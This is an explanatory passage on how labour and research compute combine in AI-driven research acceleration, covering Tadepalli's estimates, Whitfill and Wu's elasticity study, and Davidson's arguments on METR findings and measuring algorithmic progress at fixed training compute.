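Research compute here means the compute used for experiments, excluding the final training run. With research compute fixed, doubling labour makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times as much labour. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. If labour and compute grow in step, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI. This assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with labour, which the incentive alone doesn't prove.

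The exact formula matters much more when labour grows a great deal. Tadepalli's has no ceiling, so ten times as much labour gives 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much gives 12.6 times. Suppose instead that progress follows this rule, in which L and K are labour and research compute relative to today:

progress = 2/(1/L + 1/K)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives only 1.8 times as much progress, and no amount of labour could more than double progress. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in Tadepalli's formula and 0.5 in this one. Whenever it is below 1, fixed compute puts an upper limit on the progress labour can achieve.

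In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the labour and compute of four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour could easily replace compute. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two inputs could hardly replace each other. The estimate therefore depends on how large experiments need to be, which researchers have yet to settle.

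Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings count against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The findings don't test the more moderate views that Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute will stop the acceleration only once progress is several times faster than today. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

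### Measuring progress with training compute held fixed

Davidson also proposes a better way to measure how much algorithms would contribute if compute stopped growing. The usual measure overstates their contribution because part of the gain from scale-dependent algorithms comes from growth in compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how large the error is when a company measures its progress every year. Suppose its best model used 10^25 FLOP of training compute in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the usual measure gives a 3.3-fold gain.

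Davidson instead suggests training a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, the amount used in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over similarly short periods, and concludes that scale-dependent algorithms are probably not a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

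But a modest correction could still change the forecast. In many models, AI progress accelerates without more compute only if a quantity called *r* is greater than 1. Researchers often estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Replacing a 3.3-fold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.5-fold gain lowers the growth rate, and so *r*, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, changing the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

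The new measure could also err in the opposite direction. Companies choose algorithms that work well at the size of their next model. If their compute had stayed fixed, they would have looked for improvements suited to the smaller size, and might have found algorithms that work better at that size than the 2026 algorithms do. Measuring this would take more than one extra training run, because a company would have to have some researchers spend a year improving models at a fixed size.
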